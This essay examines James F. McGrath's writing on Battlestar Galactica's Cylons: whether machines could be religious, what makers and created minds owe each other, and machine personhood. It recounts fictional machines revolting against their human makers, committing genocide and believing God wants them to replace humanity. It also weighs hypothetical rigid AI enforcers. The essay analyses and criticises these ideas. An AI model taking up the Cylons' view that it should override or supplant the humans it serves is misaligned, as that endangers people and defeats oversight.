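# James F. McGrath on Battlestar Galactica's Cylons, religion and artificial minds

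## The Cylons, and how McGrath came to write about them

James F. McGrath is a New Testament scholar at Butler University in Indianapolis who also writes about religion and science fiction. The villains of *Battlestar Galactica*, an American television drama that ran from 2003 to 2009, are the Cylons, machines that believe in God. McGrath uses the series and other stories about androids (robots in human form) to ask whether an artificial mind could have a religion, what it and its makers would owe each other, and whether its existence would lower the worth of a human being.

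### The story

Glen A. Larson created the original *Battlestar Galactica* in 1978. McGrath mostly discusses the second version, usually known as the reimagined series, which Ronald D. Moore developed from Larson's. In Larson's show the Cylons were the unexplained legacy of an alien race. Moore and his co-producer David Eick changed the story so that humans had built the Cylons and some Cylons could pass for human. James H. Thrall, in *Building on the Vision* (2021), counts these two changes among their most significant.

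The humans, called the Colonials, live on twelve planets. They build metal soldiers called Centurions to serve as slaves. The Centurions revolt, fight a war against their makers and vanish for forty years. When the Cylons come back, they destroy nearly all of humanity in a surprise attack. The attack succeeds because a vain scientist, Gaius Baltar, has given his lover access to the defence computers without knowing that she is a Cylon. The survivors flee in a small fleet behind the warship *Galactica*, looking for a half-legendary planet called Earth.

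The lover is a copy of Number Six, one of seven numbered models, once eight, that look and feel human. Each model exists in many copies, and when a copy dies, its memories pass into a new body. These Cylons bleed, but for most of the story they cannot have children. The Colonials call the metal Cylons "toasters", which the Cylons take as a racial insult, and the human-looking ones "skin jobs". One Number Six describes her kind as the children of humanity.

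Late episodes reveal that five older Cylons, the Final Five, developed the human-looking models. They came from an earlier civilisation of humanoid Cylons, who had also built mechanical slaves that revolted. So a character like Number Six was made directly by other Cylons and only indirectly by the Colonials. In the last episode the remaining humans and Cylons settle on our Earth, among tribes who already live there, and become our ancestors.

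### Many gods and one God

Most Colonials believe in many gods. They pray to the Lords of Kobol, named for the world where humanity originated, whose names and characters resemble those of the Greek and Roman gods. The religion scholar Shayna Sheinfeld points out that the Colonials' religious language nevertheless sounds Jewish and Christian, with its sin, salvation, angels and sacred scrolls. Colonial religion is mostly shared ritual, though a pilot may pray alone at her locker. The fleet also includes atheists.

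Most of the Cylons who talk about religion are monotheists. They insist that the one true God gave them souls as valid as those the Lords of Kobol gave humans, and they believe they are on a mission against the unbelievers. *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica* (2025), an article on the prequel series about the origin of the Cylons, connects the massacre directly to this faith, arguing that a code that sorts everything into good and evil in the service of a god provides a justification for the attack.

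The religious contrast between Cylons and Colonials is not strict. John Cavil, the Cylon called Number One, sometimes acts as a priest but rejects the idea of Cylon souls and denies that God intervenes in events. A Number Six comes to doubt that a loving God could have commanded genocide. Baltar becomes a preacher and converts some Colonials to belief in the one God. Thrall observes that by the final season, polytheists, monotheists and Baltar's followers mourn their dead at a common service.

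By his own account, Moore planned little of this. He told the religion website Beliefnet in 2005 that he had assumed from the start that the Colonials would have many gods, because the original show seemed to imply it. The Cylons got their belief late and "sort of randomly". He was writing lines for Number Six and thought it would be interesting if she professed faith in a single God. In the longer extract from that interview in *Holy Technology*, a post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, Moore says he did this "almost by accident".

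Moore saw a pattern only afterwards, and then built on it. He had started reading a book about how monotheism displaced pagan religion in the West, and he took from it the idea that pagan cultures tended to tolerate newcomers who worshipped one God, but were not tolerated in return. This suited a story that opens with believers in one God wiping out believers in many. According to a second-hand report in the essay *Why you don't want gods in your fiction*, the network also liked the contrast, and Moore expanded it. But he admitted to Beliefnet that he had never "sat down and defined the theology of the Cylons".

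Moore took his pattern from the religious history of Europe, and his account doesn't address what an artificial mind would be likely to believe. The Cylons can help us imagine a religious machine in some detail, but they are not evidence that real machines would lean towards monotheism, or towards religion at all.

### From the New Testament to science fiction

McGrath is mainly a New Testament scholar. He holds the Clarence L. Goodwin Chair in New Testament Language and Literature at Butler, and his books include *The Only True God*, a study of early Christian monotheism. In the preface to *Theology and Science Fiction* (2016), he calls his path to studying science fiction roundabout. Butler needed him to teach outside his specialism and let him choose how, so in 2003 he developed a course on religion and science fiction. It began as a seminar for first-year students and became an upper-level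 elective that he teaches every few years.

McGrath gave some of the background in *James McGrath on Religion in Science Fiction* (2008), an interview with the website TheoFantastique. A year of long train commutes had got him reading for pleasure again, including several of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and films such as *The Matrix* had caught his attention. The success of the course led him to propose a conference paper on Christianity, Buddhism and the French theorist Jean Baudrillard in *The Matrix*. He was also invited to write an essay for a collection called *Religion as Entertainment*. His preface places that invitation after the course, but the collection is dated 2002, so the essay must have come first. In a second interview with TheoFantastique, about his 2011 book, he recalled watching *Battlestar Galactica* and *Star Trek* as far back as he can remember.

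That book was *Religion and Science Fiction*, an essay collection he edited. He complained that people in film studies, literature, theology and philosophy had each written about the subject without reading one another, and he wanted to bring them together in one book. His own chapter, "Robots, Rights and Religion", discusses our duties to artificial minds and what such minds might make of human religions. The publisher's description lists *Battlestar Galactica* among the works the volume covers, but McGrath's introduction takes its examples from other works, mainly *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. In 2016 he published *Theology and Science Fiction*, a 124-page guide and his first book on the subject as sole author.

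### What he wrote about the series

In interviews and on his blog, McGrath's comments on the reimagined series are scattered and very short.

The earliest is in the 2008 interview. A copy on another blog is dated 17 February 2008, so he was speaking before the final season. He offers the series as an example of how technology raises ethical questions, and says in a single sentence that it gives viewers a chance to ask what it means to be human. He then turns to artificial intelligence in general and argues that it need not demean us. Elsewhere in the interview he cites Larson as one of many Mormons in science fiction, and says he is looking forward to the new season.

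A year later, on 17 February 2009, he published *Machines Named John and their Questions for God* on his blog at the religion website Patheos. The post has five short paragraphs and discusses both Cavil, who complains to one of his makers about the body she gave him, and a robot from a *Terminator* series.

The fullest of these texts is *Bye Bye Battlestar*, an undated four-paragraph post that he evidently wrote soon after the finale of March 2009. One paragraph uses the ending against intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. McGrath argues that even if we had inherited some of our traits from designed beings, this would only push the problem back to another world, and we would still have to ask where the first designer came from.

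McGrath wrote that he was "happier than some" with the religious side of the finale, which left some viewers furious. The novelist George R. R. Martin (2009) complained on his blog that the series ended with "God Did It", a deus ex machina that any beginner should know to avoid. *Treating the Divine in Science Fiction*, an essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School, reports that many viewers felt betrayed, and suggests that a good number of them had come from *Babylon 5*, which did offer material explanations. McGrath liked the ending because it left God a mystery. He writes that fundamentalists want religion to answer life's questions, whereas other believers find hints, symbols and pointers to something beyond. He was pleased to hear characters describe God as a force of nature that takes no one's side.

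This does not really answer Martin's objection to the craft, which is that a writer who lets God resolve the plot has avoided the work of resolving it. That can be a lazy way to finish a story even if the God is as mysterious as McGrath wants.

There is little from McGrath on the Cylons after that. On 22 July 2011 he shared, without comment, a call for papers about the *Battlestar Galactica* phenomenon. The call invites articles on the prequel, *Caprica*, and he tagged the post with that title. In *Westworld and Religion* (2018) he writes at greater length about a different android series, without bringing in the Cylons. He says in that post that very little of *Westworld* would benefit from commentary on a blog, and that the series deserves academic analysis instead. Perhaps he felt the same about *Battlestar Galactica*.

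Together, the 2008 answers and the two posts on Cavil and the finale come to fewer than a thousand words, and none of them discusses the Cylons' belief in one God. McGrath's thinking about religious machines is found in his longer work on robots in general, and any application of that work to the Cylons needs its own justification.

### Stories as a way into questions

The brevity also has something to do with McGrath's method, which he sets out in the introduction to the 2016 book. He starts with the word "theology", whose roots suggest the study of God, but nobody can study God directly, as a biologist studies living things. Many theologians would add that anything a human mind could grasp in that way would not be God. McGrath notes that this reply assumes a single God beyond human understanding. He wants a definition that allows for other views, so he settles on "systematic thought about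 one's own beliefs" on religious matters, including the divine.

The definition does not depend on what the believer is made of. McGrath does not apply this point to the Cylons here, but it follows that a Number Six who thinks through whether a loving God could have wanted the massacre is doing theology, and so is Cavil when he argues that God has no hand in events. The definition assumes that the believer has beliefs, and whether a real machine could have beliefs of its own is a harder question.

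He then criticizes a popular way of writing about the subject, which is to search films and novels for Christ figures and other religious parallels. He thinks this is superficial and also risky, because a reader can easily press a religious framework onto a story and distort both. *Battlestar Galactica* supports his view rather well. One of its parallels has a real history, since Larson was a Mormon and Kobol is plainly a reworking of Kolob, the star nearest to God's dwelling in Mormon scripture. But the Cylons reminded viewers of several different religions. The writer Jana Riess told Beliefnet that they seemed almost a caricature of evangelical Christians. Other viewers saw Islamic militants, and one Cylon's talk of reincarnation sounded Buddhist. On a single message board, one person found the show anti-Christian and another found it anti-Muslim. Moore conceded that there was something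 of all these traditions in the mix, so no single one explains the Cylons.

McGrath instead begins with a question that runs through a great deal of science fiction and uses particular stories to illustrate it. He avoids discussing any of them in detail, so readers who have never seen the show in question miss nothing. His use of stories differs from the practice he has just objected to, turning them into illustrations of religious teaching, because people who do that know beforehand what a story will illustrate, while he uses it to open a question. But his method also leaves out details that bear on the questions he wants to ask, such as the Cylons' disagreement about God and the fact that other Cylons made them.

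For the larger relationship between theology and science fiction he borrows a scheme from Ian Barbour, a well-known writer on science and religion. Barbour distinguished four ways in which the two can stand to each other, and McGrath adapts them:

- Conflict: only one of the two can be right, or can last.
- Independence: they have nothing to do with each other.
- Dialogue: each has something to learn from the other.
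- Integration: they belong together in a single view of things.

McGrath prefers some of these to others. Science fiction imagines the human future and the part science will play in it, so calling it inherently hostile to theology implies that humanity must one day choose between science and religion. Some writers have portrayed that future, but McGrath points out that this doesn't make it likely or desirable. Against independence, he argues that even if science and religion are separate spheres, a story in which one of them has no role implies that a major part of human expression has no place in the future. There should therefore at least be dialogue between the two. He thinks integration is better still, and his evidence is that the most interesting science fiction has theological themes at its core.

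That evidence holds only if theology means asking about existence, transcendence and meaning, rather than a narrow sectarian enterprise. This definition is much wider than the one McGrath began with, and the argument depends heavily on it. If every story that raises questions about the meaning of existence counts as theological, it is not surprising that the best stories do.

McGrath does not place *Battlestar Galactica* in the scheme. It would fit poorly under conflict, because its most advanced machines are also its most zealous believers, which contradicts the old assumption that technology drives religion out. The finale comes closest to integration because it makes the divine force part of the plot, alongside the spaceships and the genetics, which is roughly what Martin could not forgive.

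## Whether artificial minds would have a religion

McGrath discusses religious machines mainly in the second half of "Robots, Rights and Religion". The passage most useful for thinking about the Cylons is about how an android would read scripture. Gizmodo's *Would Artificially Intelligent Androids Be Religious Fundamentalists?* quotes it at length.

### The literal-minded android

McGrath notes that theologians have long expressed their central doctrines in symbols and metaphors. An android that took "the Lord is my shepherd" literally would conclude that God keeps sheep. McGrath therefore suggests that androids may need to be able to think symbolically before they can have religious beliefs at all.

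McGrath then supposes that androids are literal-minded anyway. He thinks it "extremely unlikely" that a "super-logical and ultra-literal" machine would become a fundamentalist, frightening as that prospect is, because fundamentalists say they take the whole Bible literally but none does. The Old Testament, for instance, forbids cloth that mixes wool and linen and prescribes death for working on the Sabbath, and few fundamentalists observe either law. An android that read every verse literally would soon notice this selectivity and reject it.

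But an android that rejected the fundamentalists for their inconsistency might try to enforce every biblical law in every detail. McGrath says this possibility "should indeed worry us".

Fundamentalists can answer the charge of selectivity by pointing to the New Testament, which many Christians believe releases them from much of the law given to ancient Israel. An android that read the New Testament literally could accept this as a good reason. McGrath must therefore also claim that fundamentalists pick and choose where their scripture gives them no permission. This is probably true, since few of them sell their possessions and give to the poor, as Jesus tells his followers to do in Luke's gospel.

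The danger at the end of McGrath's argument doesn't require a religious machine. An android could punish people for working on the Sabbath if it had a list of commands and the power to enforce them. It wouldn't have to understand metaphor or believe in God. By his first step, such a machine might not count as religious, and it would be just as frightening if it enforced a secular legal code.

The literal-minded robot is also a rather dated figure. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including sermons, commentaries and poems, and they easily understand a metaphor about a shepherd. A religious machine descended from them would be unlikely to go wrong simply by taking metaphors literally.

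The Cylons suggest a different way to go wrong, since they show that a believer can be capable of reading symbolically and still fail to do so where it matters. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Cylon Religion*, a page on a fan-written encyclopedia, they claim to know the Colonials' scriptures better than the Colonials do, but they don't think those scriptures are literally true. They accept that the Lords of Kobol existed but not that they were gods. Yet they read God's command to be fruitful very narrowly. They count only biological reproduction, not making another copy of a Number Six, so they set up "farms" on the conquered planets to try to produce half-human, half-Cylon children. Much like the selective readers McGrath describes, they can read one text with sophistication and another far too literally.

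### Androids in the pews

McGrath expects churches to divide over whether to welcome religious androids. In another passage that Gizmodo quotes, he admits that nobody can know for certain, but he thinks some denominations would surely see no reason to welcome them, while others would make room for artificial people as they have for "every conceivable category of human persons". The Southern Baptist Convention, a large Protestant body in the United States, has leaned towards refusal. In 2019 its ethics commission denied that any technology should have the identity, worth, dignity or moral agency of a human being.

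The comparison between androids and groups of people whom churches once excluded is weaker than it looks. A church that turned people away because of their race could change its mind by appealing to its existing teaching that all human beings are God's children. An android can't appeal to that teaching, because the dispute is about whether it is one of God's children.

The prequel series *Caprica* dramatizes this dispute. In the last episode, Clarice Willow, a human priestess and secret monotheist, preaches to Cylon workers in a virtual church. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Apotheosis (episode)*, she tells them that they are alive because they can ask whether they are, and that they are God's children, as humans are. She plans to ask the head of the monotheist church to recognize them. Her welcome seems sincere, but she also uses it to raise an army, prophesying that someone will set the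 Cylons free and that they will rise up and crush their creators.

McGrath, as Gizmodo paraphrases him, imagines religious groups paying for the mass production of androids with a built-in inclination towards particular religious practices, so that their faith could claim the most adherents. McBride (2015), in *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity*, expects parents to buy robots that help raise their children and to want those robots to teach right and wrong according to the family's religion, which would create a market for religious robots.

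Simple religious robots already exist. Kōdaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has a preaching robot called Mindar, which the temple's priests regard as an incarnation of Kannon, a figure of compassion. Mindar did not choose to preach, and its programmers decided what it would say.

McGrath's literalism argument is less convincing for a machine whose makers want to spread a doctrine than for a logical machine left to itself. His literal android rejects its teachers' religion because what they practise contradicts what they profess. It can only do this if its makers have left it free to judge them. A group that could install an inclination towards its religion could presumably also install its habits of selective reading, or a disposition to trust its preachers when verses seem to conflict, which would make the android well suited to fundamentalism.

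Makers can fail to give artificial minds the beliefs they intend. According to Battlestar Wiki, the Cylons' own creators gave them a belief in one God, and nobody knows whether the atheism of the Number Ones was deliberate or a programming error. If a church ordered a million artificial believers, some might likewise reject its teachings. The church would also face a dilemma about the rest, because machines that just recite a creed add nothing to the number of the faithful, while machines that really believe are people it manufactured to increase that number.

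McGrath also hopes for most from machines that can disagree with their makers. In *Theology and Science Fiction Radio Interview and Review*, McGrath (2018) relays the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's summary of what he told one of its programmes. He imagined that superintelligent machines might develop religious thought, answer some of the questions theologians have struggled with, and perhaps become prophets or gurus. They would be no use for this if they could only repeat their programmers' theology.

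### Where the Cylons got their faith

McGrath leaves the Cylons' faith unexplained. Moore, *Caprica* and the finale each supply an explanation, and they have quite different implications for actual machines.

Moore attributes the Cylons' religion to their self-awareness. He told Beliefnet that when they became sentient, they began to ask why they were here and whether there was something more. He called this the most direct reflection of himself in the show. In his view, such questions are fundamental to a thinking person and "inevitably" lead to questions about faith and what happens after death.

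If he is right, any self-aware machine would eventually face religious questions, whoever had built it, but it would not have to become religious. In the same interview, Moore said he had moved from Catholicism to atheism, then to agnosticism and an interest in Eastern religions. Cavil is as self-aware as any other Cylon, and he believes in no god.

The questions themselves may also not be inevitable. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, Dorobantu finds theology more open to the idea of religious robots than naturalistic accounts are, which explain religion without appealing to God. On the naturalistic accounts, human religion depended heavily on the peculiarities of our bodies, needs, ways of thinking and evolutionary history. A machine could lack all of these and still be aware of itself.

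The Cylons, for example, have a prayer for facing death, the Prayer to the Cloud of Unknowing. According to Battlestar Wiki, they use it when they have no new body to wake up in. An artificial mind with reliable backups might have little need for such a prayer.

Some scholars of religion are more confident than Dorobantu's naturalists that robots would be interested in religion. They point out that people use religion to make sense of their lives and relationships, and they expect a robot would want to do the same if it lived among us and equalled us in intellect, free will and feeling. On one version of this view, the important abilities are social. A robot that could follow stories and metaphors, keep up long relationships and treat even an unseen other as a person would be close to something like prayer. This seems plausible to me as a conditional, but much of the conclusion is built into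 the assumption that the robot has human feelings and a human need for company, and a very intelligent machine might have neither.

*Caprica* traces the Cylons' faith to Zoe Graystone, a teenager who secretly belongs to a monotheist minority. Before she dies in a bombing, she makes a self-aware digital copy of herself, which ends up inside her father's prototype Centurion. His company unknowingly passes elements of her personality to every Cylon it makes. These predispose the Centurions to monotheism, and Clarice's preaching then converts them. Later the Final Five, who come from a polytheistic people, build the Centurions' faith into the humanoid models, such as Number Six.

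Of the three explanations, this one best fits the machines we have. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many professions of faith, so a chatbot can produce a moving prayer by recombining what others have written. The prayer is very weak evidence that the chatbot believes anything, though it is good evidence about human religion. Dorobantu asks how we could tell whether a program's religious behaviour was genuine. In his introduction to the 2011 collection, McGrath offers little hope of a test. He thinks we understand our own minds so poorly that any attempt to detect similar self-awareness in a machine "may be doomed from the outset".

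An inherited belief can still be sincere. Most human believers also got their religion from the people who raised them. Questioning an inherited belief might be a better sign of sincerity, as when one Number Six comes to doubt that a loving God wanted the massacre. But a chatbot can imitate religious doubt as well as it imitates belief, because human writing is full of both.

The finale reveals that God exists in the world of the series. For much of the series, Baltar sees and hears a Number Six who is invisible to everyone else and could easily be a hallucination. According to SlashFilm's *A Simple Line From Number Six Brought Religion To Battlestar Galactica*, she turns out to be real and an agent of the god the Cylons worship.

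Ada Palmer, the historian and novelist who wrote the University of Chicago Divinity School essay on the divine in science fiction, says that a huge portion of viewers were well past the line "I see angels" before they realized that the writers meant actual angels. She compares the series with the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a guardian angel visits an ordinary American town. The audience accepts him because nothing else in the story could explain him. If the same angel appears on a starship, the audience will first think of aliens, a malfunction or a hallucination. McGrath reposted part of her discussion without comment in *New Reviews of Theology and Science Fiction* in 2018.

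A real machine that reported hearing from God would get the same reaction. Its engineers would first look for a fault or for something in its training data, and they would be right to. But if a God did speak to machines, that would be the most important cause of their faith, and an account of their programming would leave it out. We could then learn something about God from the Cylons' faith, but hardly anything about what artificial minds tend to believe.

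Even if the Cylons are right that there is one God, they may be disastrously wrong about what he wants. According to Battlestar Wiki, they think God directed humanity to create them as a more perfect replacement, and that they can't reach their full potential until humans, their parents, are gone. That belief is hard to reconcile with the God of the finale, who takes no one's side.

When Neuman (2009) asked Moore whether the ending reflected his own beliefs, Moore called himself an agnostic and said the show had explored "one God, many gods, no gods, who knows". Even so, Palmer thinks the story's ending rules out an atheist reading, and she seems to be right.

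### One God, intolerance and absolute rules

Whichever of these explanations is right, the Cylons don't all share the same beliefs. Moore told Beliefnet that Number Six has a strict but odd sense of what God wants, while Leoben, the Number Two, is more of a thinker. He gave Leoben ideas about enlightenment and reincarnation to separate the Cylons from easy Christian stereotypes. Leoben also says that we are all God. Cavil, according to SlashFilm's *Why Battlestar Galactica Dove Into Stories About Religion*, often puts the word "God" in air quotes. The same article suggests that the Cylons prefer one God with a single plan because it is orderly, and see the Colonials' many gods as a sign of human chaos. Even if a preference for order led them to monotheism, their disagreements about religion help to cause a civil war, in which the devout Twos, Sixes and Eights oppose the atheist Ones and their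 allies.

This complicates the debate about whether the series is an attack on monotheism. *Rejecting Monotheism?* (2008), a research note in the *Journal of Contemporary Religion*, discusses Moore's interview with Beliefnet. According to its abstract, he claimed that the contrast between Colonials and Cylons was a deliberate statement about tolerance and the intolerance of modern monotheistic religions. That is stronger than what Moore said about the contrast, which he had hit on by accident. In the same interview, he also denies that the Cylons are just stand-ins for fundamentalist Christians. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cylon Politics and Religion* makes the more modest claim that most people raised as Christians, Muslims or Jews assume monotheism is superior, and that the series questions this by making its villains dogmatic monotheists.

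The polytheists are not especially tolerant, though. In *Caprica*, most monotheists have to hide their beliefs, and the government treats them all as terrorists, although only some of them are. Sheinfeld describes an episode of the reimagined series in which the Sons of Ares, a group of polytheists, attack Baltar's followers. Baltar responds by breaking up a temple service and throwing a statuette of Zeus to the ground. The Cylons, by contrast, tolerate Colonial religion during their otherwise brutal occupation of the human settlement on New Caprica.

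Nathan Lamarche's *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica* applies the worry about intolerance to real AI. He notes that the first sentient machine in *Caprica* keeps its creator's religious beliefs and biases, and that a copy of one young woman became the framework for all the Cylons. He argues that real developers are also a narrow group whose assumptions pass into their systems. If those systems come to make law or judge people by an absolute code of good and evil, people may be unable to argue with that code or change it. He fears most for queer people and other minorities. He says this is "no criticism of faith" and that his target is institutions that use religion as permission for abuse.

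That qualification matters more than Lamarche's title suggests. He fears something close to McGrath's android enforcing every biblical law. In both cases the harm comes from rigid rules backed by power, which an atheist machine could apply as well as a devout one. Lamarche's own evidence supports this. He quotes Cylons on New Caprica who propose public executions and insist that they must "increase control", but they never mention God in the lines he quotes.

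## Makers, the rights of what they make, and the fear of machines

Cavil believes in no god, but he can directly blame his maker, Ellen Tigh, one of the Final Five. He is furious that she gave him a human body. McGrath's discussion of their quarrel, in a Patheos post of February 2009, is the closest he comes to an argument about the Cylons themselves.

### Cavil's eyes and God's joints

John Cavil complains that he has to look at wonders like supernovas through "ridiculous gelatinous orbs" that pick up only part of the spectrum. McGrath contrasts him with Data, the *Star Trek* android who wants to be human. Cavil resents his human limits and would rather have a machine's wider powers.

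McGrath pairs him with another John, the robot John Henry in *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*. While playing with action figures, John Henry notices that their ball-and-socket joints differ from his own. Agent Ellison tells him that his body copies the human form, and that humans are made in God's image. John Henry then wants to ask God why he did not give humans more ball-and-socket joints.

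McGrath takes the question seriously. His reply comes to four claims:

1. Human bodies are not the best possible bodies.
2. Evolution helps explain why. Without it, the idea that our bodily form is in God's image becomes "borderline inexplicable".
3. Our imperfection and our long evolutionary history seem to have given us free will and creativity.
4. Free will and creativity are what people have historically meant by the image of God.

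If all four are true, we shouldn't look for God's image in our joints, and the same history that gave us our limits also made us like God in the ways that matter. Some viewers complained that *Battlestar Galactica*'s writers didn't know where their story was going, and McGrath points out that evolution had no planned direction either.

The first two claims are sound. Natural selection can only modify bodies that already exist, so it leaves awkward compromises that an engineer starting afresh would avoid. The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which McGrath doesn't defend. Chimpanzees have as long an evolutionary history as we do and equally imperfect bodies, so history and imperfection can't be enough to explain what is special about us. Perhaps he means that a creature who can't do everything has to choose and improvise, but creativity that limits helped to produce need not still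 depend on them. Astronomers are no less free or creative for using X-ray telescopes to detect what their eyes cannot, so Cavil could accept McGrath's whole reply and still ask for better eyes.

The fourth claim relies on one of several readings of the image of God. Reiss (2023), in *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?*, notes that the phrase is rare in the scriptures and that interpreters have found the likeness in human attributes, a vocation or relationships. If the image is a task that God gives to a creature, such as caring for the earth, it hardly matters whether the creature evolved.

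McGrath's reply also defends God better than it defends Ellen. It helps God because, on the evolutionary account, nobody chose our joints one by one. The flaws in Cavil's eyes also go back to evolution, but his makers chose to copy the human form. Ellen could answer that a machine with different senses would have been somebody else, so she has taken nothing from Cavil. That might satisfy a Cylon who only wished she had made him differently, but he could also want better senses now.

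McGrath's argument does not exclude designed minds from the image of God. He describes how humans seem to have acquired free will and creativity through evolution, but he does not claim that evolution is their only possible source. Aircraft can fly even though they did not evolve the ability as birds did. If the image of God consists in free will and creativity, whatever their origin, Cavil has a good case for inclusion. He argues with his maker, invents insults for his own eyes and rejects the human life she intended for him.

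McGrath's post *Chappie* (2015) discusses a harsher version of the same complaint. In the film of that name, Deon puts the robot he makes in a body that will die within days. McGrath asks why a benevolent creator would make something destined to die, but doesn't answer. Human parents also have children who will die, and we don't usually blame them, because they have no immortal body to offer. A maker's responsibility seems to grow with the alternatives available, and both Deon and Ellen had more of them than any parent.

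Chappie saves Deon, his dying maker, by moving Deon's consciousness into a robot. McGrath takes from the film that children can transform their parents' lives and do great things despite a bad upbringing. A created mind with a real grievance might therefore respond differently from Cavil.

### Disgust from the maker's side

Cavil is disgusted that Ellen gave him a body like her own. McGrath has also considered the disgust a maker might feel. In *What has Coruscant to Do with Jerusalem?* (2016), his response to a set of articles on science fiction and the Hebrew Bible, he discusses a question from Ryan Higgins, one of the contributors. Robots that look almost human often strike us as creepy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Higgins asks whether God reacts the same way to humans, who are not quite divine but not entirely different from him.

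McGrath responds by asking whether the apparent revulsion of the God of the Bible reveals something about God, or only about the human authors who portrayed him that way. He regards both the Bible and science fiction as works of human imagination, which inform us about the universe only as far as human insight does.

The same caution applies to the Colonials, although McGrath doesn't mention them here. Baltar sleeps with a Number Six without suspecting anything. People start to call her a "skin job" only once they know where she came from, so their revulsion isn't evidence of anything they had noticed about her. McGrath's article suggests a better reason for unease when he writes that villains often disturb us because they look just like us and yet seem to lack our moral sense. Number Six has just helped to kill billions of people, so it is reasonable to fear that she lacks it.

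People may find robots unsettling even when they understand why. In *Doctor Who: The Robots of Death* (2015), a post on an episode of the British series, McGrath is impressed that the characters discuss exactly what makes robots creepy and even treat "robophobia" as an exaggerated response, but he says the robots still unsettled him.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, argued in 2007 that people in science fiction approach intelligent machines with a mixture of fear and fascination, much like the one the theologian Rudolf Otto found in the experience of the holy. This fits Baltar, who is terrified of Number Six but can't leave her alone. But awe is no better than disgust as a guide to whether a machine is a person, since a thunderstorm can also inspire awe.

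### Who counts as a person

McGrath himself judges a machine's claim to rights by its mind. In the 2011 chapter "Robots, Rights and Religion", he argues that if we can make machines that think, feel or become self-aware, we will have to ask about their rights as persons. He starts from a 1993 joke by the physicist Amit Goswami that such machines would require a new organization for the equality of human and artificial intelligence, which McGrath thinks society might really need.

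He also remarks in the chapter that artificial intelligence is the one area where science fiction has failed to become fact quickly. That was fair in 2011 but is now out of date. By late 2026 AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859.

This progress makes the "or" in McGrath's condition more important, because machines may not develop thought, feeling and self-awareness together. Software that proves theorems thinks in at least some sense, but if it feels nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could hurt it. We can certainly wrong animals that feel pain, though many of them may have little self-awareness. Feeling seems to matter most for rights against cruelty, while a right to run one's own life presumably requires thought as well. McGrath's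 condition is therefore a good reason to ask about rights, but it isn't enough to determine which ones a particular machine should have.

In the 2008 interview with TheoFantastique, McGrath said that many people find it dehumanizing to think of humans as being like machines. He argued that creating artificial intelligence "will not necessarily demean us", and would very likely force us to widen our idea of who or what is valuable. He expected contact with intelligent aliens to have the same effect.

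The first part of this answer is convincing, since nobody became worth less when the law recognized someone else's rights. But a person's share of political power shrinks when others gain the vote. If each copy of a Number Six had a vote, the Cylons could win every election by making enough copies to outvote the Colonials.

The prediction that we will widen the circle of persons is less secure. Reiss, a professor of science education at University College London, offers some historical support for it. Slaves, women, children and foreigners have all gained recognition as persons in many places, often after long resistance. In 1927 five women asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the word "persons" in the country's founding act included women. The court decided that it did not, but the women appealed to the Privy Council in London, which ruled in their favour in 1929. Courts have since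 granted some rights to a chimpanzee in Argentina and a bear in Colombia. The circle can widen, then, but people had to fight for each of these changes, and the women in Canada could speak in court. The Colonials still call Cylons "toasters" even though Cylons bleed, love and pray.

Reiss goes further than McGrath and argues that some robots will probably become persons. By the usual standard, he writes, a person has a fair degree of self-awareness and shows some rationality and moral awareness. He rejects the view that only humans can qualify. If hyperintelligent aliens colonized the Earth and declared that only members of their species were persons, he argues, we would see at once that species was the wrong test. He also points out that evolution produced persons from lifeless matter, and that each of us began as a single cell that was not a person. If mindless processes can produce persons,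 he argues, it isn't incredible that engineers could do it on purpose.

This removes an obstacle to robot personhood without showing that robots are on the way to it. Reiss appeals to emergence, the appearance of properties in a whole that its parts lack. A single molecule of water isn't wet, but enough of them together are. Adding more grains to a heap of sand, however, never makes it wet. Whether a robot could become a person therefore depends on whether computer hardware is the right kind of material, in the right arrangement, and Reiss acknowledges that persons may have to be carbon-based. He notes that engineers are already building robots partly from living tissue, so even that requirement might not exclude robots forever. He thinks it unlikely that software without a body could be a person, which would rule out a chatbot.

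Reiss also prefers to think that personhood comes in degrees. That suits the gradual growth of a child, but it creates a problem for McGrath's hope. If a being can be more of a person than an amoeba, a machine with greater self-awareness and reasoning might be more of a person than we are, a conclusion Cavil would welcome. In the *Doctor Who* post, McGrath asks whether robots would be superior to humans just because they can be stronger and more durable. Treating personhood as a threshold avoids this ranking. Everyone above the threshold counts equally, so a clever machine has no better claim than a human of modest abilities.

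McGrath has also pointed readers to other people's work on the subject. In *Replicant Lives Matter (and Robots Debating Humanity's Future)* (2017), he shares an essay by his fellow blogger Leah Schade on *Blade Runner*, a film about manufactured people called replicants. When Schade rewatched the film, she saw in it a metaphor for how Americans have viewed and treated Black people. In *ReligionProf Podcast with Juli Gittinger* (2019), he recommends Gittinger's book on personhood in science fiction. He says it takes readers looking for the souls of androids and aliens and helps them "discover and explore our own".

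Reading androids as mirrors of ourselves can teach us something about prejudice. But if a replicant simply stands for an oppressed human, the film is about human rights, and we don't have to decide whether a real replicant would have rights. McGrath treats the status of actual machines as a separate question. In the same 2019 post, he mentions robots that help Butler students learn to code and says we can all agree that those are not persons.

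### Rights after a massacre

A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy objects to using the Cylons to illustrate these issues. He finds it very hard to take their moral claims seriously when they have just exterminated tens of billions of innocent people. He adds that earlier science fiction had already overworked the moral status of artificial life.

The objection is right about some of the Cylons' claims. They think they are humanity's rightful replacement and that God is on their side, but people who have committed genocide have no business lecturing their victims about justice. The Cylons' years of slavery explain their anger but don't excuse killing children who had never owned a Centurion.

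A being can have rights without being innocent. A murderer still has a right to a fair trial and a right not to be tortured. The charge of genocide against the Cylons even supports their claim to be persons, because only someone who can understand what they are doing can be guilty of it. If a Centurion were only a machine, we would treat the deaths it caused as an industrial accident and blame the manufacturer.

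Guilt also belongs to individuals. The Number Six who comes to doubt that God wanted the massacre is in a different position from one who still celebrates it, and a Cylon activated afterwards had no part in it. If the Centurions could think and feel, their makers wronged them by enslaving them, and the later attack doesn't change that.

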